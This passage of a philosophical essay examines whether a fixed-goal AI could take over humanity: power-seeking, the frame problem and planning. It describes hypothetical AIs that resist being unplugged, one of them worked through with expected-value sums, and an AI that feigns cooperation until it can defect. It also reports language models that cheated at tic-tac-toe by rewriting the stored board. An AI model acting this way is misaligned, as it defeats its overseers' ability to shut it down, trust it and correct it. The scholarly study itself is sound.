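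This route requires very little of any single AI. A system that handles insurance claims can contribute without understanding power, so it needs neither Carlsmith's strategic awareness nor an ability to redefine problems. Müller and Cannon's argument therefore gives no reason to rule this route out. It isn't quite a case of an AI overpowering humanity, though, because there may be no agent that takes control and holds it against resistance. People would also have many years to notice and respond. Kulveit and colleagues think the response could fail because the institutions people would use to organize it would no longer depend on them. How likely this is depends on whether people keep some source of bargaining power, such as ownership or the vote, once withholding their work no longer gives them any.

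### Is intelligence the same as power?

People who argue that cleverness brings power usually cite the human species, since humans are only somewhat cleverer than chimpanzees yet control what happens to them. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist whom *Superintelligence 8* quotes, objects that a much larger growth in brain size came before humans appeared and brought no such power. He asks whether a supercomputer might be to humanity what an elephant is to a mouse. Carlsmith shares the worry behind the argument but has a similar doubt about it, because chimpanzees are much cleverer than mice but have never controlled what happens to mice. He adds that a single human without education or help might do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments. Much of people's power comes from tools, knowledge and organizations that earlier generations left them.

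This weakens the idea that a better brain automatically brings power. It is less reassuring about an AI that can read what people have written, use their tools and work inside their organizations, because such an AI gains the same advantages. Carlsmith makes this point about groups and technology, which AI systems could also create and use.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue against equating intelligence with power. They define power as the ability to change one's environment, and argue that people can limit how much of it an AI gets, however capable the AI becomes. Businesses adopt new technology slowly where mistakes are dangerous. They test it in small jobs before they trust it with larger ones, so a system that pursued its objective with no regard for context would fail long before anyone put it in charge of a power station.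 Defenders would also have AI, and could use it to find security flaws before attackers did.

The argument about small jobs is strong against a clumsy paperclip maximizer but weaker against one that models others' values well enough to know what its supervisors want to see. In Bostrom's scenario, the AI pretends to be cooperative until it no longer needs to. Narayanan and Kapoor consider such deception an important engineering problem that developers can work on like any other. Much then depends on whether supervisors can catch a system that is better at deceiving them than they are at detecting deception.

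Karnofsky argues that a balance of power among companies and governments doesn't help if their AIs side with one another, because the outcome depends on the total strength of the AIs compared with that of the humans. This is true if the defenders' AIs also want to overthrow them, as he assumes. If most of those AIs remain loyal, an AI that rebels faces humans and AIs together, and may lose its advantage in speed and numbers. But loyalty might fail everywhere at once. If a company guards its network with a copy of the model that is attacking it, the copy may not protect it well.

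An AI would also face physical obstacles. In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the research organization RAND examined whether AI could cause human extinction through nuclear war, disease or changes to the climate. It judged this immensely difficult, because people are numerous, adaptable and spread over the planet, but could not rule it out. An AI would need to adopt extinction as an objective, gain control of key physical systems, keep itself running without human maintenance, and persuade or deceive people for long enough to avoid being stopped. The last three requirements are matters of skill and access.

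RAND's findings apply less directly to overpowering humanity, which doesn't require killing everyone. An AI that keeps people alive can also have them maintain its power supply. It may not need robots either. Bostrom thinks human helpers could do an AI's physical work until it had machines of its own. Control over people may therefore matter more than control over machines in a takeover without extinction.

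Some evidence also suggests that AI's usefulness doesn't quickly turn into wealth. Fortune's *Buried in OpenAI's latest research* (2026) reports that OpenAI found no statistically significant correlation between companies' revenue per employee and how much their employees used its AI. This is a reason for caution about Karnofsky's suggestion that human-level AIs could soon build a "virtual economy" as large as the human one. But revenue per employee depends on many things besides software, and the study was about people using AI at work, so it is weak evidence about what an AI working for itself could earn.

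Even an AI strong enough to take what it wanted might find it better to bargain. In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026), the economist Henry Thompson imagines an AI that needs zinc to make paperclips and can either buy the zinc from the humans who own it or steal it. The AI gains most from stealing without being punished, less from buying, and least from stealing and being punished. If the humans would lose less by punishing the theft than by accepting it, they will punish it, and an AI that foresees this will buy the zinc. Thompson then supposes that the humans cannot punish the AI. It may still restrain itself if they can leave for a rival AI's territory, or if it is patient enough to care about what they will produce later. It would then tax them without ruining them, as a sensible autocrat does.

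Thompson presents this as an optimistic result, and it is compared with extinction. But an autocrat that people can never remove has still overpowered them, even if it keeps taxes low. Its restraint also depends on needing what people produce. If machines could mine the zinc more cheaply, the AI would have little reason to keep the people it taxes in business.

### Would it want to?

An AI with all the necessary abilities would still need a reason to use them against people. Bostrom and others expect most powerful agents to have one, since power helps with almost any final goal. The philosopher David Thorstad divides this idea into three increasingly strong claims in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). The first is that power would help agents reach a wide range of goals. The second is that a wide range of agents would therefore pursue power. The argument for existential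 risk needs the third, that they would pursue it to a degree that permanently disempowers humanity if they succeed.

Thorstad accepts that money would help him reach many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and other people. In *Instrumental Convergence?*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow notes that a billion dollars would be useful to most people, but few of them try to earn it because the attempt would take too much time and would probably fail. An AI whose only goal is to fetch someone a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to stop and gather resources.

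The best-known formal argument on the other side comes from a 2021 paper by the AI researcher Alexander Turner and colleagues, which Thorstad examines in detail. In a simplified version, an agent can either shut down permanently or enter a room with two states and stay forever in whichever it prefers. There are six ways to assign the values 1, 2 and 3 to shutdown and the two states. Shutdown gets the highest value in only two of them, so the agent avoids it in the other four. With nine states in the room, it would avoid shutdown in nine cases out of ten. Turner and colleagues conjecture from results like these that agents will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

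Thorstad replies that counting cases doesn't tell us how a particular agent will turn out. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers gives a possible agent that would rather rob her, but luck alone doesn't explain why he isn't that agent. He also imagines replacing shutdown with "Dreamland," a large network of harmless states that an agent can never leave. By the same counting, most agents would choose Dreamland. So either engineers have an easy way to make AI safe, or the number of available states is a poor guide to what an agent will want.

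This is a strong objection to the counting argument, but it is less clear what to expect from a purely instrumental agent. Thorstad says he doesn't rob banks because he has several values, while the paperclip agent has only one. A purely instrumental agent could also have several final goals, including human welfare, and it would keep them without questioning them. But if training gave it a bad goal, it couldn't correct the mistake by reflecting on it. Thorstad expects a superintelligence to be capable of enough moral learning that it would rather shut itself down than disempower humanity. An agent that can't judge ends would have to acquire that preference in some other way.

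Tarsney is more sympathetic to the idea that agents tend to seek power, and works out when it predicts their behavior. He treats power as the range of lotteries open to an agent, where a lottery assigns a probability to each possible outcome. If one situation offers every lottery that another does and more, an agent that maximizes expected utility can't do worse by choosing it. But real choices usually open some possibilities and close others. For example, suppose there are four outcomes. Option A lets an agent rule out one of them and leaves the other three equally likely. Option B lets it raise the chance of one outcome to 1/2 and leaves the others at 1/6 each.

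- An agent that gives one terrible outcome a utility of 0 and the other three a utility of 1 gets an expected utility of 1 from A and 5/6 from B. It chooses A.
- An agent that gives one wonderful outcome a utility of 1 and the other three a utility of 0 gets 1/3 from A and 1/2 from B. It chooses B.

Neither option simply gives more power than the other, so knowing that agents like power doesn't help predict the choice. But every agent of this kind would find absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, at least as good as any other situation, whatever its goals. Nearly absolute power would be nearly as attractive, unless the agent already expected to do very well without it or would have to give up too much to seek it. Tarsney thinks that in a world of many strong rivals, where nobody can hope for such power, knowing that power is generally useful may not help us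 much in predicting what agents will do.

Doubts about whether an AI would try to overpower humanity don't settle whether it could. Thorstad mentions the objection that AI may never become powerful enough to disempower humanity, but sets it aside to examine motives. Even if he is right that few AIs would seek such power on their own, a person could tell one to seek it. And according to Tarsney, the motive partly depends on competence, because an agent has most reason to seek near-absolute power when it has a good chance of getting it.

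## Can an agent with a fixed goal look beyond its task?

A chess program can beat every human player without considering its power supply. Müller and Cannon think more skill at chess won't make such a program dangerous unless it can also look beyond the frame of the game and treat other things as relevant.

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, imagines a chess robot that does look beyond its game. Its only goal is to win as many games as possible against good players. It can't win games while unplugged, so it has a reason to stop people from unplugging it. If its maker keeps trying, it has a reason to kill him, because its utility function gives no negative weight to murder. It also has a reason to rob banks, because money would buy it chess books and tutors.

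But the nephew already knows that machines need electricity and that people can pull plugs. Müller and Cannon ask how a machine that had only ever compared chess moves came to think about such things. They answer that Omohundro has given it a feature of general intelligence without saying so. They quote the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who thought the ability to jump out of a task and survey what one has done was an inherent property of intelligence. For example, an adult playing chess with a small child may let the child win so that both enjoy the game, or may stop playing because something more important has come up.

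### The frame problem

The term "frame" comes from a puzzle that AI researchers described in 1969. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* separates a technical version of it from a philosophical one.

The technical version concerns programs that reason by formal logic. Suppose a program has one rule for how painting a block changes its color and another for how moving a block changes its position. If the program paints a red block blue and then moves it to the garden, it can't conclude that the block is still blue, because neither rule excludes a change of color during the move. A programmer could add a rule for every property that each action leaves unchanged, but 100 actions and 1,000 properties would require almost 100,000 rules. Logicians have since found compact ways to state that things stay as they are unless something changes them, and this version is more or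 less solved.

The philosophical version is harder. When a robot takes a teacup out of a cupboard, the teapot stays where it was, but a spoon lying in the cup moves too. A robot that knows as much as a person can't recheck everything it knows whenever it moves an arm, so it should recheck only what is relevant. But what is relevant depends on the task. A robot making tea needs to register that it can now fill the cup, while one cleaning the cupboard needs to register that the shelf is now bare. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that a program with rules for recognizing the context would need a broader context in which to interpret those rules, and so on without end. Chess programs avoid this difficulty because everything that could be relevant to a game is known in advance.

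Müller and Cannon illustrate the difference with a foot soldier and a general. The soldier looks for good ways to carry out an order. He may think hard about staying alive, but his problem is still how to carry out the order. The general has to keep working out what the problem is, because events on the battlefield change what matters. She may even decide to lose a battle to win the war. Müller and Cannon think that calling both activities "problem solving" hides the fact that only the general moves between frames.

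The general has a skill that the soldier doesn't need, but the example doesn't show her judging a final goal. She gives up the battle, an instrumental goal, because it no longer serves the war. She would be judging a final goal if she asked whether the war was worth winning for its own sake, and plenty of successful generals have presumably never asked that. The adult who lets a child win is a better example, though a pleasant afternoon may have been the adult's final goal all along.

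### What a superhuman Go player could think

Müller and Cannon also imagine AlphaGo+++, a massively improved version of the Go program AlphaGo, and list the thoughts that their opponents would allow it. According to them, it is supposed to be able to think that:

- it could win by bribing its opponent, so it will rob a bank;
- it cannot win at Go if it is turned off;
- dominating the world would improve its chances of achieving its goals;
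- it should kill all humans, because that would improve its chances of winning.

An agent whose fixed goal is to win at Go supposedly could not think that winning by superior play is more honorable than winning by bribery, that it is responsible for its actions, that world domination may violate people's rights, that consistent goals are better than inconsistent ones, or that some things are more important than its winning at Go. Müller and Cannon find it arbitrary to rule out these thoughts while allowing the agent others.

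They are right about several of these thoughts. A machine planning to dominate the world needs to foresee that people will suffer and feel wronged, since such people fight back. It also has a practical reason to prefer consistent goals, because an agent with conflicting goals may undo its own work. Of the examples above, the thought that some things are more important than winning at Go comes closest to being a judgment about ends.

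### How the power supply becomes relevant

The main reply to Müller and Cannon is that an agent can come to consider its power supply without being able to judge ends. What it considers depends on its design, specifically what its model of the world covers, which actions it can take, and what its goal is defined over. Two Go players with equally fixed goals can therefore differ in what they consider.

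Suppose the first player's goal is defined over board positions. It gives a utility of 1 to a finished board on which it has won and 0 to one on which it has lost. Its model contains only boards, and its actions are the legal moves. It calculates that one move leads to victory with a probability of 70% and another with a probability of 60%:

- Better move: 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7
- Worse move: 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6

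A game-playing program choosing between two moves picks the one it estimates is more likely to win. Every line of play in its model ends in a finished game, so its calculation leaves out the technician who may be about to unplug it. A stronger program of this kind would estimate the two chances of winning more accurately, but its calculation would still leave out the technician.

The second player's utility is the total number of games it will ever win. It models the building and the people in it, and it can send messages as well as make moves. It expects to play 1,000 more games and win 90% of them, but there is a 50% chance that the technician will unplug it tonight, before it has played any. It could spend the time it takes to play 100 games arranging a backup power supply, which would cut the chance of losing power tonight to 10%.

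- Keep playing: 0.5 × 900 + 0.5 × 0 = 450 wins
- Arrange backup power: 0.9 × 810 + 0.1 × 0 = 729 wins

So the player arranges the backup. The thought "I cannot win if I am turned off" is represented in each sum by a zero, the player's chance of winning if it is turned off. The player uses the same rule as the first one and never evaluates whether winning at Go is worthwhile.

All three features have to be in place:

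| Goal defined over | World model covers | Possible actions | Role of "I cannot win if I am turned off" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board positions | The board | Moves | The agent can't form the thought |
| Board positions | The board and the building | Moves and messages | The agent may know it, but it affects no choice |
| All future games | The board | Moves and messages | It would matter, but the agent can't form the thought |
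| All future games | The board and the building | Moves | The agent knows it but can do little about it |
| All future games | The board and the building | Moves and messages | The agent protects its power supply |

Goals can also have an intermediate scope. An agent that wants only to win its current game, in the real world and not just on an abstract board, cares whether it is unplugged before the game ends. More generally, *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, by the research group AI Impacts, grants that maximizing utility seems to give an agent an interest in controlling everything, at least for many utility functions.

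Omohundro's robot differs from the ordinary chess program because it had a different goal from the start. Its goal of "as many games as possible" is about the future of the world rather than a position on a board. Müller and Cannon are therefore right that more skill at chess wouldn't turn the program into the robot. But a designer could build the robot directly, and it wouldn't need to be able to question its goal.

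They could still object that the example assumes the ability they want explained. The agent's model already includes the technician, the plug and the backup supply, and the agent already knows which of them affect its chances. In a real building, it would have to pick out the few things that matter from countless others.

### Considering a thought and accepting it

The table explains how a Go player could have the dangerous thoughts. Häggström tries to explain why it might reject the ethical ones, using his distinction between weak accessibility (being able to consider a thought) and strong accessibility (being able to conclude that it is true). A superintelligence can consider anything that people can, so every thought on Müller and Cannon's lists is weakly accessible to it. But greater intelligence can make some thoughts less strongly accessible. For example, an intelligent agent is less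 likely than a foolish one to conclude, falsely, that the moon is made of green cheese.

Häggström applies this to the thought that killing all humans has negative utility, everything else being equal. For an agent that cares only about winning at Go, "negative utility" means fewer wins. If everything else is equal, including the number of wins, killing all humans has zero utility, so the agent correctly rejects the thought. If we instead define "negative utility" as, say, more suffering and less pleasure, the agent might agree that the thought is true and carry on, because it doesn't care about suffering.

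If he is right, there is a natural boundary after all between what an agent believes and what moves it to act. But he reaches this conclusion by letting the agent's own goal determine what words like "better" mean. He admits that the argument would fail if there were objective moral truths that moved every sufficiently intelligent agent to act on them.

Steven Byrnes, who discussed the paper online with Müller and Cannon, offered a thought experiment that puts a human in the Go player's position. In it, you learn beyond doubt that someone has locked everyone in the world in secret prisons and put you alone in a lifelike simulation. The people you meet there are characters without consciousness. There is a Go board somewhere in the simulation. If white wins, everyone goes free, but if black wins, everyone, including your children, will be tortured forever.

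Byrnes then goes through the lists and says you would happily bribe the character playing black. You would protect your own life, since nobody else will play for white, and you would want power over anyone who might affect the game. You would keep promises when a good reputation helped white, but you wouldn't value keeping them for its own sake. If a character suggested that some things are more important than winning at Go, you would wonder what they could possibly be. Your frame isn't narrow, because you might use anything in the simulated world to help white win.

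The thought experiment makes it easier to believe that a single-minded agent needn't be stupid, but it is weaker as evidence about machines. Winning is only an instrumental goal for you, because you want white to win out of love for your children. You also bring to the game a sense of what matters that you learned over a lifetime of caring about many things. Byrnes explains that he needed the prisons only because human readers find it hard to imagine caring about Go alone. A real Go maximizer could know all about suffering and be as indifferent to it as a video game player is to the colored blocks in Breakout. Even if that is true, imagining yourself inside a machine doesn't show how the machine would find the relevant facts.

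### A mind that considers everything

Another participant in the discussion proposed AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal reward-seeking agent, as a counterexample. AIXI considers every possible computer program that could have produced its observations. It gives more weight to shorter programs, with each additional bit halving a program's weight, and then picks the actions with the highest expected reward. AIXI has a fixed goal but no narrow frame, since it can consider any hypothesis that a computer can express.

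Müller and Cannon answer that AIXI can't be an example of an agent that reasons about its goals and keeps them, because it can't reason about its goals at all. This reply protects the claim that a superintelligence able to reflect on its goals might change them. But it also creates a serious problem for them, because if AIXI can't judge ends and can still take anything in its environment into account, a wide frame doesn't require the ability to judge ends, at least in principle.

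AIXI shows this only in principle, because it needs unlimited computing power, and even the restricted version that the participant had in mind would need more than the universe could supply. Unlike AIXI, a real machine can't consider everything, so it has to decide what is relevant.

Heylighen bases a newer version of the frame argument on this limit. A chess player with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns faces 30^60, or roughly 4 × 10^88, possible games, more than the number of particles in the universe. The real world presents even more possibilities. A paperclip maker that set out to eliminate every obstacle would have to consider hurricanes, termites, software bugs and nesting birds, and its precautions would interfere with one another. For instance, metal beams keep out termites but rust. In Heylighen's view, organisms cope because they have many separate values, such as fear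 and hunger, that direct their attention before they begin to reason. He thinks an agent that judged everything by one utility function would be overwhelmed by the possibilities.

The chess figure doesn't support this conclusion, because programs whose only goal is to win at chess face the same number of possible games and play better than any human. AlphaZero learned which positions tend to lead to victory, and it examines only the more promising lines of play. Heylighen defines values as systematic preferences, so AlphaZero's preference for certain positions counts as a value, but it is a preference about the means to winning. The paperclip maker doesn't have to foresee every obstacle either, just as people can build factories without listing everything that might go wrong.

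Heylighen's better point is that such rules of thumb work only in their own field. AlphaZero's ability to evaluate board positions is useless for running a factory, and it is much harder to learn what is relevant in the world at large than on a board. Yet his account of how organisms solved this problem somewhat supports his opponents' case. He says that natural selection produced fear, hunger and taste as stand-ins for a single standard, survival and reproduction. Training that rewards a machine for one thing might similarly give it many stand-ins. The machine might come to care about some of them for their own sake, as people care about how food tastes. It would then have several final goals, but it still wouldn't need to be able to question them.

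### Models that changed the game

Recent experiments show real AI systems tampering with a game to win it. In *Winning at All Cost* (2025), language models played tic-tac-toe in a setting where they could also alter the game itself. Among the models that cheated, the most common strategy was to rewrite the record of the board so that they already had a winning line or needed only one more move. OpenAI's o3-mini described this as "adjusting" the state of the game in its favor. Some models changed the rules instead, for example so that a full board counted as a win for them.

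These models could do this because they knew that a computer stored the board and they had a way to change what it stored, whereas a machine that can only output legal moves never could, however well it played. Their behavior therefore fits the explanation in terms of world models, actions and goals. Their goal was always to win, and they treated more of their surroundings as a means to it.

However, moving from a board to the file that records it is a smaller step than moving to electricity supplies and banks. The examples from o3-mini also come from runs labeled "creative" and "evil," so the instructions may have encouraged the model to look for tricks. The experiment is evidence that a model can look beyond its task to reach a given goal, but because language models learn from human writing, it can't show that a machine without such training would do the same.

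Müller and Cannon might add that the cheating models hadn't understood their task, since a person would know that altering the board isn't really winning. Cannon's *An Enactive Approach to Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence* similarly distinguishes solving a problem from solving it in the relevant way. An AI that stopped climate change by getting rid of people would have solved the problem, but not in the relevant way. This is a serious failure from its users' point of view, but it doesn't make the AI less powerful. It would have noticed that people are highly relevant to the climate, and would only have failed to treat their lives as a reason to leave them alone.

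### Where standards of relevance come from

In the lecture slides *On the role of ethics in (meta)cognition*, Müller (2022) describes general intelligence as defining problems as well as solving them. His example of widening the frame is the question "Should I try to win this game of chess?", and his example of reflecting on goals is "Is winning important?" An agent with a fixed goal can answer the first question. For example, a Go player that wants to win as often as possible should lose on purpose if its opponent is a sponsor who will pay for a hundred more games. But it can't decide whether winning is important in itself, because it has no further goal to judge it by. So although Müller groups the two abilities together, an agent can widen the frame without being able to reflect on its goals, at least when the question about the frame is about means.

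The frame argument still leaves a doubt about whether a goal simply given to a machine could ever make things relevant to it. Cannon contrasts two views of relevance. On the view common in AI, the problem determines what is relevant. The off switch is relevant to Stuart Russell's coffee-fetching robot because the robot can't fetch coffee once it is switched off. The other view comes from enactivism, a school of cognitive science that explains the mind through the way living things maintain themselves. On this view, relevance depends on what kind of being the agent is. Even a single cell has to tell food from waste, or it dies. Cannon regards the two approaches as compatible.

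Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024), in *Naturalizing relevance realization*, take the second view much further. They argue that algorithms work in a "small world" where problems are already definite, while organisms live in a "large world" of scarce and ambiguous clues and must turn vague problems into definite ones before they can reason about them. They think an agent must want something to find anything relevant, and that true wanting comes only from the constant need to stay alive. They conclude that no algorithm can fully capture the ability to find what is relevant.

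If Jaeger and colleagues are right, computer programs may never have the general competence that a takeover requires. But this would be just as true of a program that reflected on its goals, so their theory gives no special reason to think that what programs lack is the ability to judge ends. It even suggests that this ability isn't what they lack, because it attributes a sense of relevance to all organisms, including bacteria. A bacterium has a stake in the outcome of its search for sugar, though it can't ask whether sugar is worth having.

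It is less clear why a machine would need such a stake to perform well. Language models already pick out what matters in long, messy conversations, even though failing doesn't threaten their survival. Jaeger and colleagues could reply that the models get their sense of relevance from the living people who wrote the training text.

A fixed goal determines what counts as success, but not which description of a situation to work with or how long to keep looking for overlooked facts. The philosopher Jerry Fodor called the latter "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking." An agent needs further standards for these decisions. It can learn them through repeated attempts, as AlphaZero did over a huge number of games. An agent would get far less practice at overpowering humanity, because people would respond to a failed attempt, so it would have to rely on standards learned from other tasks. These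 would still be standards for judging means and evidence. It is an open question whether a machine could learn them well enough without borrowing from people who also judge ends, and the frame argument alone doesn't settle it.

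## Does long-range planning require judging which ends are worth having?

Taking control of humanity's future would probably require plans that run for years and still work after many surprises. An agent with a fixed goal would have to decide what to aim for next, when to change course and which projects to abandon, without asking whether the goal was worth pursuing. Several philosophers have given reasons to doubt that anyone could reason well about action in this way, though they were writing about people.

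They argue against instrumentalism. Fehige (2001), in *Instrumentalism*, defines it as the view that people can choose their means more or less rationally, but that no end is in itself more rational than another. Instrumentalism could be wrong because it leaves out something people ought to do, or something they need in order to get things done. Only the second omission would handicap a machine in a struggle for power.

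### Does the rule about means need support?

Most philosophers agree that reason requires people to take the means to their ends. Korsgaard (1997), in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, asks what gives this requirement its authority. Her argument runs roughly like this:

1. Reason requires a person to take the means to an end only if she has a reason to pursue that end.
2. Merely having an end doesn't give her a reason to pursue it.
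3. So there must be other principles that tell her which ends to adopt.
- Conclusion: A rule about means can't be the only requirement of practical reason.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason* explains why many philosophers think having an end isn't enough to give someone a reason to pursue it. If it were, people could create reasons just by adopting ends. A man could give himself a good reason to stand in a puddle by making wet socks his aim in life.

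One reply to Korsgaard is that the rule of taking the means to one's ends demands only consistency. A burglar who wants to open a safe can satisfy it by fetching a drill or by giving up burglary, so the rule doesn't imply that he has a good reason to fetch the drill. On this reading, Korsgaard's opponents can keep the rule without adding a principle about which ends to have.

But even if Korsgaard is right, her conclusion is about what justifies an action, while success in a struggle for power depends on which actions work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) separates what an agent has reason to do from what fits its other attitudes. Its example is a madman who wants above all to start a nuclear war and knows that pressing a certain button will start one. Pressing the button fits his aim and starts the war, whether or not he has any good reason to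 press it. He can work out how to start the war as well as anyone, because how to achieve something is, as *The Self-Sufficiency of Instrumental Reason* points out, a theoretical question about what is the case.

An agent also needs a disposition to act on what it knows about the means to its ends. In an example from the philosopher John Broome, a man wants to live and knows that his hotel is on fire and that the window is the only way out, but he sits on the windowsill singing until the flames reach him. Giving him the further end of doing whatever instrumental rationality requires wouldn't help, because without the disposition he would fail to act on that end too. A chess program has such a disposition within its game, since it plays the move it rates highest, and its designers didn't have to give it any view about whether chess is worthwhile.

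Korsgaard could answer that a program like this doesn't really act. Wallace (2001) describes her view that choosing an end means committing oneself to a principle about what counts as a reason. By that standard, the program has never chosen an end. But if it took control of people's future, whether it counted as an agent would matter little to them.

A more practical version of her worry is that people who stop believing in a project often stop working on it, and that a sense that their work matters keeps many of them going for decades. This is probably true, but it is a fact about human motivation. The paperclip agent doesn't need to believe that paperclips are worth having to keep choosing the plan that leads to the most of them.

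### Learning what matters in a new place

The philosopher Elijah Millgram's argument bears more directly on power, because it is about what an agent can manage to do. Buckareff, in *Elijah Millgram, Practical Induction*, a review of Millgram's 1997 book, presents reasoning that we can put in these steps:

1. Agents often meet new situations in which the desires they already have are suddenly obsolete.
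2. Predictions about such a situation lead to action only if the agent has a desire that matches them, and no agent has desires general enough for every new situation.
3. So an agent can make coherent plans in a new field only if it can learn from experience what is worth caring about.
- Conclusion: An agent that reasons only about how to satisfy the desires it already has will fail in new surroundings.

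Millgram calls this kind of learning practical induction. Suppose a woman from a flat country takes a job in a mountain village. None of her old desires has anything to do with climbing. She goes climbing with some colleagues, finds one climb worthwhile and then another, and concludes that climbing is worth doing. Eventually, she plans her holidays around it.

An instrumentalist would instead say that she wanted to enjoy herself, noticed that she enjoyed climbing and predicted that she would enjoy it again. On this account, her prediction is ordinary induction about facts, and she already had the desire for enjoyment. Buckareff raises an objection of this kind, using beer as his example, and isn't certain that Millgram has an adequate answer. Millgram's answer is that people usually lack the desires these descriptions require, because they keep encountering things they never had occasion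 to want.

This isn't true of every possible agent, though it may be true of people. The paperclip agent's utility function ranks any two futures by the number of paperclips in them, including futures with materials and enemies that nobody has yet imagined. On an unfamiliar planet, the agent would have to learn what was useful and might need new methods, but it could still judge its options by how many paperclips they would produce.

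Millgram's argument applies more strongly to an agent with many narrow desires. Training might produce a machine that likes tidy code, high test scores and satisfied customers but has no broader goal. If it were put in charge of a country, it might flounder in the way Millgram predicts. It would then need either practical induction or a more general goal, and a general goal would be enough even if the machine could never question it.

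Millgram also thinks that practical induction unifies an agent, because people use what they have learned about how much things matter to settle conflicts among their concerns. A parent with a sick child and an urgent deadline has to compare two things that matter in different ways. The paperclip agent avoids this problem because it cares only about paperclips, so it can compare a mine with a patent by estimating how many paperclips each will bring.

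### Ends that are too vague to plan for

Aurel Kolnai, David Wiggins and Henry Richardson drew attention to a different difficulty, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes in its entry on practical reason. People want to succeed in their careers and be loyal to their friends without knowing exactly what this requires of them. The argument goes like this:

1. People's most important ends are often vague.
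2. Nobody can look for the means to a vague end before making it more specific.
3. Making an end more specific is different from finding a means to it, because it settles what would count as achieving the end.
- Conclusion: Planning for such ends requires reasoning about the ends themselves.

In *Deliberation and Practical Reason*, Wiggins (1980) distinguishes a means to an end from a part of an end. A cloak is a means to keeping warm because it causes warmth. Other things count in themselves as realizing the end, wholly or partly. Suppose a couple want a good retirement and might live in a cottage by the sea or in a flat near their grandchildren. Each option is a different idea of what a good retirement is, rather than a cause of one in the way that a cloak causes warmth.

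Richardson (1994) argues that people can rationally choose between versions of an end by picking the one that fits best with all their other ends. If the couple also want to keep singing in their choir, that counts in favor of the flat.

A machine's goal might be precise from the start, like winning at Go, but goals about the wider world are harder to make precise. The paperclip agent may have to decide whether a bent molecule that holds two other molecules together is a paperclip. It can put off that decision and spend years acquiring factories, money and electricity, which will be useful either way. The couple can likewise start saving before they have chosen a home. The claim that nobody can look for means to a vague end is therefore too strong, especially for power, the means that matters most here, because power is useful under almost any interpretation of a goal.

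Making an end more specific is also different from judging whether it is worth having. The couple are asking what a good retirement would be, not whether to want one. An AI system told to make a company successful can try to predict what the person giving the instruction would count as success, which means judging evidence about someone else's wishes. The difference can become slight, since a new interpretation may discard much of what the agent originally wanted. An unclear goal may also cause more trouble for an agent that reflects on it. But a planner can make considerable progress without resolving these difficulties.

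Kolnai's own position even supports the view that long-range planning doesn't require judging ends. According to *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality*, he held that all genuinely practical reasoning is about ends, and that reasoning about means is theoretical. If so, a machine could lack practical reason and still be an excellent planner, since planning would consist of working out what causes what.

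### How a planner gives up a subgoal

A long plan has many instrumental goals, or subgoals, and a planner that can't drop them will fail. Subgoals can come from a fixed goal without any sense of what is worth wanting, even though dropping them may seem to require one. *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals* (Fourie, 2025) explains how subgoals arise using Aristotle's idea of hypothetical necessity. If a designer imposes an end on a system that pursues it over a long time, certain conditions become necessary for reaching that end, and the system will tend to pursue them too.

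A planner can rank its subgoals with a value function, which estimates how much reward the agent can expect from a given situation onward:

V(s) = expected total reward from situation s onward

AlphaZero used a learned function of this kind to evaluate board positions. Suppose the paperclip agent has one too, and that its reward is the number of paperclips it makes. The agent needs wire. It estimates that owning a wire mill would lead to 10,000 paperclips, a long-term contract with a supplier to 6,000, and having neither to 2,000. It estimates a 60% chance of buying the mill and a 90% chance of getting the contract, and it has time to try for only one.

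- Try for the mill: 0.6 × 10,000 + 0.4 × 2,000 = 6,800
- Try for the contract: 0.9 × 6,000 + 0.1 × 2,000 = 5,600

So the agent makes buying the mill a subgoal. After months of negotiation, a rival bidder appears, and the agent now estimates a 30% chance of getting it. The contract is still available on the same terms.

- Keep trying for the mill: 0.3 × 10,000 + 0.7 × 2,000 = 4,400
- Switch to the contract: 0.9 × 6,000 + 0.1 × 2,000 = 5,600

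The agent gives up the mill. It would have done so as soon as its chance fell below 45%. Neither sum includes the months it has already spent, so they don't tempt it to carry on, though they might tempt a human buyer.

The agent can also learn that a subgoal was never as good as it looked. A simple rule for this is to move each estimate part of the way toward what actually happened:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (result − old estimate)

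α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how fast the agent learns. Suppose α is 0.5 and the agent bought a mill, which broke down often and led to only 7,000 paperclips. The agent's estimate for owning a mill falls from 10,000 to 8,500. If a second mill also leads to 7,000, the estimate falls to 7,750. Trying for a third, again with a 60% chance of success, is then worth 0.6 × 7,750 + 0.4 × 2,000 = 5,450. This is less than the 5,600 for trying for a contract, so the agent stops trying to buy mills.

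This looks a lot like Millgram's practical induction. The agent has learned from experience that something it used to pursue isn't worth pursuing, and it generalizes from particular mills to mills in general. But it judges every mill by the same standard, the number of paperclips, and no experience can change that standard.

The method gets harder to use as plans get longer. An agent that makes a move in year one of a twenty-year plan can't wait until the end to find out whether the move was good. Learning programs deal with this by treating their later estimates as provisional results. If the situation after a move looks better than expected, the program raises its estimate for the situation before it. This works well when the later estimates are reliable, but a mistaken idea of what year ten should look like can mislead the agent throughout the first nine years, which would be a failure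 to judge means.

### Adopting new ends for instrumental reasons

So far the planner has kept one final goal and changed only its subgoals. People also acquire new final goals, and Schmidtz (2008) argues in *Choosing Ends* that means-end reasoning can explain how. His example is Kate, a teenager who wants to settle on a career but doesn't yet know which one. She decides to become a surgeon and in time comes to pursue surgery for its own sake.

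Schmidtz calls the goal of settling on a career a maieutic end, after the Greek word for midwifery, because a person achieves it by giving birth to other ends. His account depends on distinguishing the reasons for choosing an end from the reasons for pursuing it. Kate chose surgery because she wanted a career, but that doesn't have to be why she pursues it now. Someone might develop a love of writing because it will help him get a university job, and still love writing after he retires.

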